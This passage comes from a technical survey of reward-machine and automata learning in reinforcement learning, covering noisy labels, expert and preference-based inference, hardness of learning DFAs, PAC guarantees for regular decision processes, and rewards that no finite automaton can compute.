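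The experiments compared this method with two alternatives over ten runs. In a mining task with fluctuating prices, the method by Xu and colleagues, which assumes noise-free rewards, inferred ever larger machines until it ran out of time. The second alternative, which repeated each surprising trace 20 times and averaged the results, worked but was slower. In a farming task, it needed only five repetitions of each trace but still got stuck, because random changes in the crop made exact repetition very unlikely. When the rewards had no noise, all three methods did equally well.

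### Unreliable labels

Parac and colleagues keep the rewards simple and allow errors in the events that the machine reads. Their method, Prob-IRM, requires a probability for each event at each step. The outcome of each episode must also be known with certainty. The reward is 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 for an incomplete episode.

Even a good sensor can leave a lot of doubt about rare events. OfficeWorld has coffee machines in 2 of its 108 cells. If a coffee sensor is right 99% of the time in every cell, and the agent is equally likely to be in any cell, a positive reading means only a 65% chance that the agent is at a coffee machine.

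Prob-IRM draws ten possible event sequences from each uncertain trace. A logic-based learning program then looks for a simple machine that agrees with most of the sequences, giving more weight to those that come up often. While acting, the agent tracks a probability for each machine state. It learns a new machine when these probabilities are, on average, too far from the actual outcomes of episodes.

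In the main experiments, Parac and colleagues added noise only to the sensor for the first event each task required, or to two sensors when either of two events could come first. With 10% errors, agents solved all three OfficeWorld tasks about as well as agents with handwritten machines, but took longer to learn. With 20% errors, they solved two of the tasks but did worse on the third, which required visiting four places in order. An earlier method that treats every label as correct solved these tasks with perfect sensors but did much worse with noisy ones.

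Long tasks remain hard because the chance of recording a success without error falls exponentially with the number of events. In a separate test with a 20% error rate, performance was high for sequences of up to three places but fell sharply at five.

Prob-IRM is also not guaranteed to converge, because it may dismiss a genuine example as noise. Parac and colleagues construct a task in which reaching either A or B counts as success. The learner alternates forever between a machine that recognizes only A and one that recognizes only B, even though all labels are correct. Each further switch takes exponentially more traces, so they expect this to be rare in practice.

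### Watching an expert

An agent may also have to infer the task from somebody else's behaviour, without seeing any rewards or events. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) assumes that the learner knows an expert's policy (the probability of each action after each history), the environment's transition probabilities, and an upper limit on the number of machine states.

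If the expert acts differently in the same place after two histories, those histories must lead to different machine states. In the corridor, the expert goes left in the hall after arriving from the office, but right after arriving from the coffee machine. A logic solver searches for a machine and a labelling function that send the two histories in every such pair to different states. Existing methods can then find reward amounts that fit the expert's policy.

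Shehab and colleagues prove that histories longer than |S|u² steps add no constraints, where u is the maximum number of machine states. For a 4 × 4 grid and a four-state machine, this is 256 steps. Histories of nine steps were enough in their experiments, but in a task of patrolling four rooms in order, even these produced 414 million pairs, which took about 25 gigabytes to store. From a random sample of these pairs, the solver recovered the correct machine and grouping of cells into rooms, up to renaming of states and labels.

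A version that uses less memory and time starts with short histories and keeps a sample of the machines consistent with the answers so far. It then asks about pairs of longer histories on which those machines split about evenly, so that one answer can eliminate many candidates. On the patrol task, this reduced the memory for the pairs to 0.15 gigabytes and the average running time from about two hours to one. With the larger of two sample sizes, 29 of 30 trials had found only correct solutions by the time histories were 13 steps long.

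The method requires the expert's exact action probabilities. A learner that has only demonstrations would have to estimate them, and Shehab and colleagues leave the effect of estimation errors to future work.

### Comparisons instead of numbers

People often find it easier to compare two outcomes than to assign a number to each. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) adapts L* to a teacher who makes such comparisons. Its algorithm, REMAP, replaces each membership query with questions about which of two sequences has the higher value, or whether the values are equal.

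The table of answers then contains unknowns instead of numbers. In the corridor, the teacher would say that c, h, o is better than o, and that o and h are equally good. REMAP gives equal sequences the same unknown and stores the inequalities as constraints. This is enough to decide whether two access words are equivalent, so the learner can find the states and transitions of a guessed automaton without knowing any rewards. A solver then satisfies the constraints by picking numbers from a list of possible values that the learner knows in advance.

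REMAP still needs some numerical information, because when a guess is wrong, the teacher must supply a counterexample and its true value. Hsiung and colleagues prove that, for an automaton with n states and k possible values, REMAP finds the smallest correct machine using at most n + k − 1 equivalence queries. The corridor needs at most four such queries. The number of comparisons is polynomial in n and the length of the longest counterexample, with an additional logarithmic factor for sorting the sequences.

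REMAP was tested on 14 tasks from OfficeWorld and a Minecraft-like grid, with 100 runs per task. When the teacher was a program that could compare two machines exactly, REMAP always learned the correct machine. When the teacher only checked random sequences, REMAP sometimes stopped too early with a wrong machine. This became rarer as the teacher checked more sequences for each guess. No people took part, and the teacher's comparisons were always consistent.

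### No events given

Most methods for learning reward machines assume that a designer has chosen the relevant events, such as "coffee picked up". *Detecting Hidden Triggers* learns from raw states, actions and rewards, using contradictions in the rewards as evidence of hidden machine states. In the corridor, for example, the transition (H, right, O) sometimes earns 0 and sometimes 1. An integer program, which optimizes over whole-number variables subject to linear constraints, assigns a machine state to every step of the stored traces so that no such contradiction remains. The method starts with two machine states and adds more only if necessary. Among the solutions, it picks one with the fewest transitions that change the machine state. These transitions are the "hidden triggers", which replace the events a designer would have named.

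The agent acts on the current machine until it meets a new contradiction, stores that trace and solves the program again. Over ten runs each, it learned to act optimally on four OfficeWorld tasks. Total solving times varied enormously:

| Task | Stored traces (average) | Solving time |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver coffee | 4 | 0.1 seconds |
| Deliver mail | 8 | 0.6 seconds |
| Deliver both | 39 | 4,200 seconds |
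| Visit four rooms in order | 44 | 12,000 seconds |

The method needs discrete states and actions and noise-free rewards. The experiments also relied on a time-saving assumption that the machine never returns to a state it has left. This was harmless for these tasks, but in the corridor the machine returns to "empty-handed" after every delivery, so under that assumption the learner would need new states for each further cup.

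Learning is much faster when the agent receives rewards along the way, because a machine that accounts for an early contradiction often accounts for later ones too. In a task about cooking and eating breakfast, the program took about 4 seconds in total when the agent received a reward at each stage, and about 1,100 seconds when it received the same total reward only at the end. In a harder version that included washing up, the program took about 154 seconds with rewards at each stage. With the whole reward at the end, no run reached a stable solution, even after more than 100,000 seconds.

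## How hard learning is and what data cannot reveal

A better solver might have managed the hardest breakfast task, but part of the difficulty of learning automata affects every algorithm. Some questions about a reward also can't be answered with any amount of data. Whether regular rewards are learnable depends, too, on the standard used.

*Learning in the limit*, which E. Mark Gold defined in 1967, requires only that the learner eventually settles on a correct automaton. For regular languages, a learner can do this simply by listing all DFAs from smallest to largest and always guessing the first one that fits its data. If every string eventually appears with its label, the data rule out each wrong DFA listed before the first correct one, and the learner then keeps the correct one forever. Gaon and Brafman's convergence theorem is a guarantee of this kind, and it sets no bound on how long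 learning takes.

In *learning from a teacher*, the number of queries must be polynomial in the automaton's size n, so it may grow like n² or n³ but must not double with every added state. L* meets this standard. In *learning from experience*, the number of steps the agent takes is limited in the same way, but nobody supplies counterexamples. Most reinforcement learning agents have to learn this way.

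### Fitting the smallest automaton

Gold and Dana Angluin each proved in 1978 that it is NP-hard to find the smallest automaton that agrees with a fixed set of histories, each marked as rewarded or unrewarded. A fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem would give fast algorithms for a huge class of other problems, including many in scheduling and packing. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists (the conjecture P ≠ NP). Gold's proof was about a form of Mealy machine. *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples* (2022) points out that his proof does not carry over directly to DFAs with only two input symbols, and gives a new proof for them.

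*Learning Deterministic Finite-State Machines from the Prefixes of a Single String* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) reviews a short proof by Zhang that shows where the difficulty comes from. The proof starts from another NP-hard problem, colouring the points of a network with as few colours as possible so that linked points never share a colour.

Each point has a number, and each history consists of a point followed by a link that ends there. The history has a positive label if the point is the link's lower-numbered end, and a negative one otherwise. If points 1 and 2 are linked, the automaton must accept when it reads the link after point 1 and reject when it reads the same link after point 2, so it must be in different states after the two points. Points with no link between them may share a state, which means that choosing states amounts to choosing colours. A triangle needs three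 colours and, with suitable labels on the shorter histories, a DFA with four states, including the start state.

Even finding a fairly small automaton is hard in the worst case. Pitt and Warmuth proved in 1993 that if the smallest consistent DFA has m states, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee one whose size is at most any fixed power of m, unless P = NP. *Pre-Reduction Graph Products* (2014) strengthens this by showing that, for samples of total size n and any small constant ε > 0, it is NP-hard to tell whether a DFA with about n^ε states fits the data or every consistent DFA has at least n^(1−ε) states. A tree that stores the sample has about n states, so a fast algorithm can guarantee hardly any compression.

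An agent often sees a reward after every step, which labels every prefix of its history as well as the whole. Dumitru and colleagues prove that finding the smallest machine is still NP-hard with these labels, even when the data come from one long run with two input symbols and two possible rewards. This holds for both Mealy machines and DFAs. Their proof joins many short histories into one run and puts a long block of identical symbols before each. The blocks act as resets because they force any small automaton back to the same state. It is not known whether finding a machine close to the smallest from a single run is also hard.

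These results are about worst-case samples. State-merging algorithms find the smallest DFA in polynomial time if the sample contains a *characteristic* set of histories for the target, which rules out every wrong merge. The two corridor traces that allowed a wrong merge did not form such a set. A learner cannot in general check whether its sample contains one, because that depends on the automaton it is trying to find. It can check whether it has labels for every string up to some length, and an older algorithm is correct on such complete samples, but with four symbols and lengths up to ten, this requires about 1.4 million labels.

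### Predicting without an automaton

Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, showed that under cryptographic assumptions, a learner cannot efficiently predict such rewards well, even if it uses a neural network or another representation instead of a small automaton. NP-hardness alone does not rule out such a learner.

Kearns and Valiant study a learner that receives random strings with correct labels and must succeed whatever the probability distribution of the strings. The target is a DFA that accepts only strings of one length n and whose size is at most a fixed polynomial in n. The learner may output any polynomial-time program that predicts labels slightly better than guessing. Kearns and Valiant prove that a polynomial-time learner of this kind could break RSA encryption, factor a class of large numbers called Blum integers,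 and recognize quadratic residues, which are squares in modular arithmetic, so no such learner exists if any of these tasks is hard.

The proof shows that a learner for small DFAs could be used to break public-key encryption. Anyone with a public key can encrypt their own messages, which gives them unlimited examples of coded messages paired with the originals. A learner that could generalize from these examples could decode other people's messages too. Decoding is easy for the owner of the secret key, and Kearns and Valiant arrange the examples so that a small logical formula can do it. An earlier result shows that a method for learning small DFAs can also be used to learn such formulas.

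L* learns the same DFAs in polynomial time because it can choose which strings to ask about and use random examples in place of equivalence queries. Under these assumptions, choosing its own questions lets a learner solve some otherwise impossible learning problems. A reinforcement learning agent has only partial control over its examples, because it chooses its actions but may be unable to make a particular history happen.

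*When Won't Membership Queries Help?* showed that, under the same assumptions, membership queries do not make unions or intersections of several DFAs learnable in polynomial time. Such a combination is still regular, but its smallest automaton can be exponentially larger than its parts. For example, the reward for visiting all ten rooms combines ten two-state automata, one per room, into a machine with 1,024 states. L* can learn this machine, but its running time is guaranteed to be polynomial in the number of states, not the number of rooms.

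### The password example

A small machine can also be hard to find for a simpler reason. Suppose an agent chooses one of four actions at each step, and its only reward is 1 if its first ten actions match a secret sequence. A reward machine for this needs 11 states. Ten count the correct actions so far, from zero to nine, and the eleventh marks the end of the attempt. A DFA also needs an accepting state, for a total of 12.

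There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences. A wrong attempt earns 0 at every step, no matter how many of its actions were correct, so it rules out only the sequence the agent tried. If all sequences are equally likely to be correct, an agent that never repeats a sequence needs about 524,000 attempts on average, or more than five million steps, and no algorithm can do better.

With a teacher, the same reward is easy to learn. L*'s first hypothesis is that there is never a reward, and any counterexample to it must begin with the secret sequence. L* then needs at most several hundred membership queries to identify the automaton. An agent that acts as its own teacher has to find the counterexample by trying sequences, so it needs an exponential amount of experience even though the number of queries is polynomial.

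An agent that sees the machine state avoids the problem even if it knows nothing else about the machine. After each action, it can tell whether the count of correct actions went up or the attempt ended. It makes at most three wrong guesses at each position, because the fourth action must then be correct, so it fails at most 30 times before it succeeds.

| Password length | States in the reward machine | Possible passwords | Most attempts needed if the agent sees the machine state |
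|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 1,024 | 16 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,048,576 | 31 |
| 20 | 21 | about 1.1 trillion | 61 |

The agents in QR-Max and in the regret bounds for known machines have this advantage because they observe the machine state at every step. A small reward for each correct action would have the same effect, as would lights on the lock that showed the agent's progress.

### Learning guarantees for regular decision processes

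In a *regular decision process*, both the next observation and the reward may depend on the history, as long as a finite automaton can track the relevant parts of that history. An ordinary MDP with a regular reward is a special case, where the automaton's states are the states of the product MDP.

Ronca and De Giacomo's *Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (2021) gives a learning algorithm for these processes with a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. For any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, the agent finds a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of steps it needs is polynomial in 1/ε, the logarithm of 1/δ, and seven parameters of the process.

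The agent explores by choosing actions uniformly at random and ending each episode at a random time. A state-merging algorithm then builds an automaton from the episodes, giving two histories the same state if the same futures follow them with about the same frequencies. The agent plans on this automaton as it would on an MDP, outputs a policy, and repeats the process with more data and a higher limit on the number of states.

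Four of the parameters are the number of actions, the number n of automaton states, the largest reward and 1/(1 − γ). The other three are inverses of probabilities that can be exponentially small.

| Probability | Definition | A bad case |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability ρ | the chance that random actions reach a given automaton state within n steps, for the hardest state to reach | In the ten-action password, the state "nine correct" has probability 1/262,144 |
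| Distinguishability μ | how much the probability of some future differs between two automaton states, for the most similar pair | For the password's start state and its "over" state, the difference is at most 1/1,048,576 |
| Degree of determinism η | the smallest nonzero probability of any next observation | A door jams once in a million attempts, and the best action afterwards is different |

The password is thus consistent with the guarantee, because a bound that is polynomial in 1/ρ and 1/μ is exponential in the password's length.

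Ronca and De Giacomo also prove that any polynomial guarantee must depend on all seven parameters. For reachability, they use a chain in which each step moves the agent forward with probability ½ and otherwise ends the attempt, whatever the agent does. The agent can find out which action earns the reward only in the last state, which it reaches about once in a billion attempts if it has to advance 30 times. The proof for distinguishability assumes that learning the parity of an unknown subset of bits from examples is hard when some of the answers are wrong, a standard assumption in cryptography.

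When the three probabilities are not too small, merging histories helps a lot. In one of Ronca and De Giacomo's examples, an agent crosses a grid with two rows and many columns, and each column has an enemy in one of its two cells. The enemies' positions follow one of two sets of probabilities, and each time the agent runs into an enemy, all the enemies switch to the other set. An earlier method by Abadi and Brafman collected separate statistics for each history, but if no outcome has a probability above 0.6, a particular 30-step history occurs on average at most once in 4.5 million attempts. The merging algorithm pools all histories that lead to the same state, and the number of steps it needs grows only polynomially with the length of the grid.

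Polynomial bounds can still be enormous. If the agent does not know how many states to expect, the bound contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)³⁰, which is 10³⁰ for γ = 0.9. If the agent knows an upper limit on the number of states n in advance, the exponent falls to 6 and the factor to a million. The algorithm may need far fewer steps than the bound allows, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

### Learning from somebody else's data

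An offline learner has only a fixed set of episodes, produced by a *behaviour policy* it does not control. *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes* (Deb, Cipollone and colleagues, 2024) builds on RegORL, a 2023 algorithm with a PAC guarantee for this setting. The guarantee depends on the size of the process, the length of its episodes and two properties of the data.

*Concentrability* is the largest ratio of how often the optimal policy produces a given combination of automaton state, action and observation to how often the behaviour policy does. If the data come from random attempts at the ten-action password, this ratio is 4¹⁰, because the optimal policy always completes the password and the behaviour policy does so about once in a million attempts. If the optimal policy produces a combination that the behaviour policy never does, the ratio is infinite and there is no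 guarantee.

The other property is distinguishability, now measured under the behaviour policy. It can be tiny even in simple environments such as the *T-maze*, a standard test of memory. A signal at the start of a corridor shows whether the goal will be on the left or the right at the far end. Halfway along, the automaton needs two states to record the signal, but most futures are equally likely from both. The probabilities differ only for futures in which the agent reaches the end or walks back to the signal. For an agent that steps forwards or backwards at random, the chance of walking straight back six cells is 1/64, and it halves with every additional cell.

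RegORL compares the probabilities of individual futures, so it needs exponentially more data as the corridor grows. Deb and colleagues instead compare the probabilities of sets of futures, such as all those in which the agent ever sees a particular signal. In long enough episodes, a wandering agent almost always returns to the start, so this probability is close to 1 from one of the two states and 0 from the other.

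They tested a version that uses only very simple sets of futures in five small environments. It earned or tied for the highest average reward in all five, and took at most 24 seconds to learn the automaton. In the largest environment, its average reward was 0.91, compared with 0.33 for FlexFringe, an established program for learning automata. The guarantee still requires that the chosen sets separate every pair of states the learner needs to tell apart, and the learner cannot check this directly.

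### When no amount of data is enough

Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, study a more basic obstacle. If two candidate automata assign the same probability to every history that a behaviour policy can produce, even unlimited data from that policy cannot distinguish them. A Bayesian learner multiplies its initial odds by the ratio of the two probabilities, which is always 1, so the odds never change. Murjani and Patel checked the proof by computer, using Lean.

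Visiting every state of the correct automaton does not prevent this. Their example is a T-maze with two actions, "wait" and "run". Waiting produces the observation "left" or "right" with equal probability. In the cue model, the automaton remembers the first observation, and running produces it again. In the blind model, there is nothing to remember, and running also produces "left" or "right" at random.

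If the behaviour policy always waits, it visits both memory states of the cue model, each in about half of all episodes, but the two models predict the same observations under this policy. In a single episode of waiting and then running, a second observation that differs from the first would rule out the cue model, while a match would double the odds in its favour. Twenty matches in a row would multiply the odds by more than a million.

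Murjani and Patel also give a test that needs no data at all. It resembles the comparison of two reward machines, but it covers only what the behaviour policy can do:

1. Start with the pair of the two candidates' start states.
2. For each pair, check whether any action the policy can take leads to different probabilities for the next observation. If so, the data can separate the candidates, and the test reports the pair and the action.
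3. Otherwise, follow every possible action and observation to new pairs, and repeat.
4. If no pairs are left, the policy's data can never separate the candidates.

The test is correct because, on the shortest history to which the candidates assign different probabilities, their probabilities match until the last step, so the test would have reported the last action. The running time is at most proportional to the product of the numbers of pairs, actions and observations, regardless of episode length. A search through about a million pairs took 4.65 seconds. If the candidates are inseparable, rerunning the test with more actions allowed identifies the missing experiment.

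The model has no separate reward, so Murjani and Patel treat each reward as part of the observation, which works if there are finitely many reward values. Two candidates that predict the same observations but different rewards are then separable exactly when the behaviour policy can reach a step where the rewards differ.

The two coffee rules from the comparison of machines illustrate this. The strict rule rewards one delivery per request, and the loose rule rewards every delivery after the first request. Suppose the data come from a robot that delivers coffee only when a request is open. It visits every state of both machines, but it never makes the extra delivery for which the rewards would differ. Nobody can tell from its data, however much there is, which rule is in force, although the best policies are very different. Under the loose rule, the robot should keep delivering after the first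 request whether or not anybody asks again. For a robot like this, whose available actions depend on the past, the test also has to track the policy's memory, which is possible if that memory is finite.

The test can also check the distinguishability assumption behind RegORL, which earlier work took for granted. Murjani and Patel calculated the exact value in four small environments, each with a behaviour policy that never performs the decisive experiment. In the two bandit environments, the agent pulls levers, as in Gaon and Brafman's experiments.

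| Environment | Distinguishability under the original policy | After adding the missing experiment |
|---|---|---|
| T-maze | 0, assumption fails | 1/2 |
| Rotating bandit | 0, assumption fails | 1/4 |
| Cheat bandit | 0, assumption fails | 1/24 |
| Rotating maze | no two states to compare, so it holds trivially | 9/256 |

In the rotating maze, the assumption holds because the behaviour policy reaches only one automaton state at each step, leaving no pair of states to confuse, but the data still cannot distinguish the two candidate models. These policies all omit the decisive experiment, so the three failures out of four do not indicate how often the assumption fails in practice.

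A short missing experiment is easy to find by trial and error, and random actions did about as well as designed experiments in these four environments. In longer corridors, however, Murjani and Patel encountered the password problem again, because a random policy completes a particular sequence of d actions with a probability of about 1/2^d. With 25 episodes in a corridor of length 8, random actions changed the odds by a factor of about 2.5 on average, compared with about 10¹⁵ for the designed experiment.

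Designing an experiment one action at a time can also fail. In the cheat bandit, the designer must pull one particular lever and then another. Neither pull is informative alone, so a designer who always picks the most informative next action has no reason to start. The test avoids this problem by searching the pairs directly, but it needs two specific candidates. It remains an open question whether a set of data singles out one automaton among all possible ones.

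### What neural networks learn from reward alone

Many agents use a recurrent neural network instead of building an automaton. The network updates an internal memory as it reads the history, and could learn to track the machine state by itself. Allchin's 2026 study, which included the parity task described earlier, tested whether such networks do this when reward is the only training signal.

The other tasks work like parity, but a different hidden automaton determines whether the finished string earns the reward. Since Allchin knows the automaton, he can calculate the best achievable success rate. He can also train a *probe*, a linear classifier trained to predict the automaton's current state from the network's internal activity.

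Allchin trained networks directly on the correct states, and they tracked those states perfectly, even on strings four times as long as those in training. The networks are therefore able to track the states, so any failure when they are trained on reward alone comes from the difficulty of learning to do so. A standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, did little better than guessing at tracking parity on longer strings.

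With reward alone, the results were much worse. On parity with A2C, the probe was only 0.01 more accurate than always naming the most common state. With PPO, it was 0.13 to 0.20 more accurate, depending on how the algorithm credited the final reward to earlier actions. The ceiling for this network was a gain of about 0.46.

Allchin also used counters, where the agent succeeds if the string, read as a binary number, is divisible by k. The automaton must track the remainder, which takes k states. The last column of the table compares PPO's probe advantage with that of a network that also learned to predict the true state during training.

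| k | PPO's success, as a share of the best possible | PPO's probe advantage, as a share of the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 11 | 0.46 | 0.31 |

Parity and divisibility by 2 both need two states, so the number of states does not by itself explain the difficulty. Divisibility by 2 depends only on the last symbol, so the network can discard everything before it, whereas parity depends on every symbol. Parity is a *permutation automaton*, in which no symbol takes two different states to the same next state. The coffee machine is not one, because arriving at the office leaves the agent empty-handed whether or not it was carrying coffee.

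Allchin tested this distinction on 153 new random automata with three to seven states. An automaton failed the probe test if, averaged over five training runs, the probe achieved less than half of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common state. Of the 103 permutation automata, 86 failed, compared with 20 of the 50 others. Results were similar with a more powerful probe and with other thresholds. Being a permutation automaton is therefore a useful warning sign that a designer can check before training, but tasks without this property can also be hard. The password machine, for example, is hard to learn but is not a permutation automaton, because every wrong action leads to the same state.

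Learning may be hard because later random symbols hide the effect of early actions. On parity, one random symbol after the agent's action makes even and odd equally likely, so the final reward carries no information about whether the action was good unless the agent reacts to that symbol. Allchin proves a bound of this kind for agents whose later choices ignore what happened in between. Trained agents may not behave this way, so the bound does not show that learning is impossible.

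Agents rarely earned a high reward without knowing the state. Of the 106 automata that failed the probe test, only two had agents with at least 85% of the best possible success rate. But in a task where the string had to end in 1000, the probe could read the state well, and the agent still achieved only 41% of the best possible success rate. A low reward alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the agent failed to track the state or failed to use it.

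Better information helped in the tests where Allchin tried it. For divisibility by 5, he added an extra observation that revealed the state on 10% of steps and was random otherwise, and trained the network to predict it. Success rose from about half of the best possible to 93%. Potential-based shaping also brought the probe close to its reference level on parity and on divisibility by 3, but the designer has to know the automaton to calculate the potentials.

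The synthetic tasks had at most 11 states, and the failures depended on the algorithm and the amount of training. With extra training, A2C learned divisibility by 3, but the same training did not help it on parity. The random automata are also weak evidence of how common the problem is in real tasks. Allchin extracted automata from a program that validates product barcodes and from seven records of real administrative processes, such as loan applications and building permits. The barcode automaton had 20 states and was a permutation automaton, and the trained agent's probe stayed at chance. None of the seven process automata was a permutation automaton, and the agents learned all of them.

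## Rewards that no finite automaton can compute

Each of Allchin's tasks had a correct finite automaton, whether or not the agent's network tracked it. Some other rewards have no correct finite automaton. By the Myhill–Nerode test, these are the rewards with infinitely many history classes.

### Comparing two counts

Suppose a robot mixes paint by adding scoops of white (event A) and scoops of blue (event C). It earns a reward of 1 at each step where A and C have occurred equally often so far, and 0 at every other step.

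Let aⁱ be the history in which the robot has added i white scoops and nothing else. Suppose i < j and the robot adds j blue scoops after each of aⁱ and aʲ. After aʲ, the last blue scoop makes the counts equal and earns 1. After aⁱ, it leaves blue ahead by j − i and earns 0. The two histories therefore belong to different classes. Since this holds for every such pair, there are infinitely many classes, and the reward is not regular.

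The argument also shows where any particular machine fails. A machine with ten states must be in the same state after two of the eleven histories a⁰, a¹, …, a¹⁰. If those two are a³ and a⁷, the machine outputs the same reward when seven blue scoops follow either one, although the counts are equal only after a⁷.

The proof works only in environments where the difference between the counts can grow without limit. If the dispenser forces the robot to alternate between white and blue, starting with white, the difference is always 0 or 1. A two-state machine then gives the correct reward on every history that can occur.

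### What else is out of reach

Toro Icarte and colleagues cite counting the agent's visits to a state as an example of what reward machines cannot express. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) goes further and rules out any problem that involves such counting. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a machine with six states can reward an agent for reaching a state at least five times, and one with seven states can check whether the number of visits is a multiple of seven. Finite machines can count up to a fixed limit or in a fixed cycle, but they cannot compare two counts that may both grow without limit, or check a growing count for a property with no repeating pattern, such as being prime.

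Retracing a path requires more memory than counting. Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that has to find a treasure in a maze and return to the exit by the same route. If it went up, up and right to the treasure, it must come back left, down and down. On an open grid, a treasure ten cells up and ten cells to the right has 184,756 shortest routes from the exit. Each has a different way back, so the machine must be in a different state for each when the agent reaches the treasure. Comparing two counts over the same 20 steps takes only 21 states.

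If the agent may revisit cells on its way out, there are infinitely many routes and the reward is not regular. A finite maze has only finitely many routes out that never enter a cell twice, so restricting the agent to these makes the reward regular, although the automaton may be enormous.

A reward can also fail to be regular because it takes infinitely many values, as 1/n does. So does the share of successes so far, when each step is a success or a failure. Rounding makes 1/n regular, but not the share of successes. If the first k steps are successes, it takes 19k + 1 failures in a row to bring the share below 0.05, where it rounds to 0.0. A machine that outputs the share to one decimal place must therefore distinguish every k.

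*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) lists what an agent has to store for several such quantities. The running average takes two numbers, the sum and the number of steps. The Sharpe ratio, a measure of investment performance that divides the average gain by its standard deviation, takes three. The largest amount so far takes one. If the amounts come from a finite list, a machine with one state per amount can track the largest so far, so this reward is regular.

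### The payment and the total

A reward machine needs only one state to give a robot a reward of 1 for each parcel it delivers, even though the undiscounted total can grow without limit.

This is possible because regularity is a property of the reward at each step, not of the total. The automaton doesn't add up the rewards, so it needs no memory for their sum.

If the payment for each parcel instead equals the number of parcels delivered so far, the robot earns 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for its first five parcels, a total of 15 rather than 5. After n parcels, the next one pays n + 1, so every value of n has its own history class and no finite machine can compute this reward.

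A designer who cares about a total can sometimes use this distinction. Nägele and colleagues reward the agent at each step with the change in the quantity it should maximize. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final value of the quantity. If the quantity is the number of parcels, the reward is 1 per parcel, which is regular. If it is the square of the number of parcels, the reward for the Nth parcel is N² − (N − 1)² = 2N − 1, so the machine again has to keep track of N.

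Even a reward that takes only two values can require unlimited memory. Suppose the total reward should equal the absolute difference between the numbers of white and blue scoops. The reward for each scoop is then +1 or −1, depending on its colour and which colour is ahead. To determine which colour is ahead, the machine has to track a difference that can grow without limit.

### Episodes of fixed length

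If S and A are finite and every episode ends after at most n steps, every reward is regular, because there are finitely many histories and a machine can have a separate state for each. The theorem in *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* assumes finitely many reward values, which holds here because finitely many histories can produce only finitely many values.

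With a cap on string length, the restriction to regular rewards excludes nothing, but the number of states the machine needs still matters. The automaticity of a language is the smallest number of states in a DFA that correctly classifies all strings of up to n symbols. In *Automaticity and Rationality*, Shallit (2000) surveys how this number grows with n.

For strings with as many 0s as 1s, the automaticity is exactly n + 1. An automaton with n + 1 states can track the difference between the number of 0s and 1s modulo n + 1. This is enough because within n steps the difference is a multiple of n + 1 only if it is 0. When n is even, n/2 steps can produce any difference from −n/2 to n/2. For any two of these n + 1 differences, at most another n/2 steps can bring one to 0 while leaving the other nonzero, so the automaton needs a separate state for each difference.

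Shallit cites a theorem by Richard Karp that, for any non-regular language, a DFA that correctly classifies every string of length at most n needs at least (n + 3)/2 states for infinitely many n. For any language over two symbols, roughly 2ⁿ⁺²/n states are enough. This is not much smaller than a table with an entry for each of the 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 strings.

### Discounting instead of a time limit

Discounting gives a similar result for tasks that never end. By the earlier bound, if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, those after the first n steps add at most γⁿ/(1 − γ) to the return. For γ = 0.9, this bound first falls below 0.1 at n = 44. Ignoring all rewards after step 44 therefore changes the return of any policy by less than 0.1, or 1% of the largest possible return.

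*A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025) uses a slightly longer horizon with a simpler formula, 1/(1 − γ) times the natural logarithm of the largest return divided by the tolerated loss, which gives 47 steps here. Cutting the tolerated loss tenfold adds only about 23 steps at γ = 0.9, while raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the horizon ten times longer for the same relative accuracy.

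Over two symbols, a table of all histories of up to 44 steps has 2⁴⁵ − 1 entries, or about 3.5 × 10¹³. A machine that compares white and blue scoops can instead store the difference between their counts, which is one of 89 values from −44 to 44. By Shallit's formula, 45 states are enough if the counter wraps around.

This cyclic counter doesn't have to stop at step 44, so it needs no clock. It gives a reward of 1 whenever the counts are equal, and after step 44 it can also give 1 when they differ by 45, 90 and so on. Its rewards are never lower than the true ones, and the excess adds less than 0.1 to any policy's return. A policy optimal for the counter's rewards is therefore within 0.1 of optimal for the true ones.

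How well this works for other rewards depends on how fast the number of states grows with n. The last column in the table uses the same 1% tolerance with γ = 0.99.

| Reward at each step | States for n steps | n = 44 (γ = 0.9) | n = 459 (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if A and C have occurred equally often | n + 1 | 45 | 460 |
| Share of successes so far | at most n(n + 1)/2 | 990 | 105,570 |
| 1 if the history reads the same backwards | more than 2^(n/2) | at least 8.4 million | at least 1.7 × 10⁶⁹ |
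| Any reward, by storing every history | 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 | 3.5 × 10¹³ | 3.0 × 10¹³⁸ |

The third row follows from Shallit's bound for palindromes, which are strings that read the same in both directions. Checking for a palindrome is like checking whether an agent retraced its path, because the second half must repeat the first in reverse. Comparisons and averages have small regular approximations, but retracing has them only for short paths.

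Small automata can also approximate some rewards that grow without limit. Suppose again that the reward for each parcel is the number delivered so far, with at most one parcel per step and γ = 0.9. A machine that stops counting at 66 and gives a reward of 66 for every later parcel needs 66 states. It lowers the return by at most 100 · 0.9⁶⁶, which is less than 0.1, while the largest possible return is 100.

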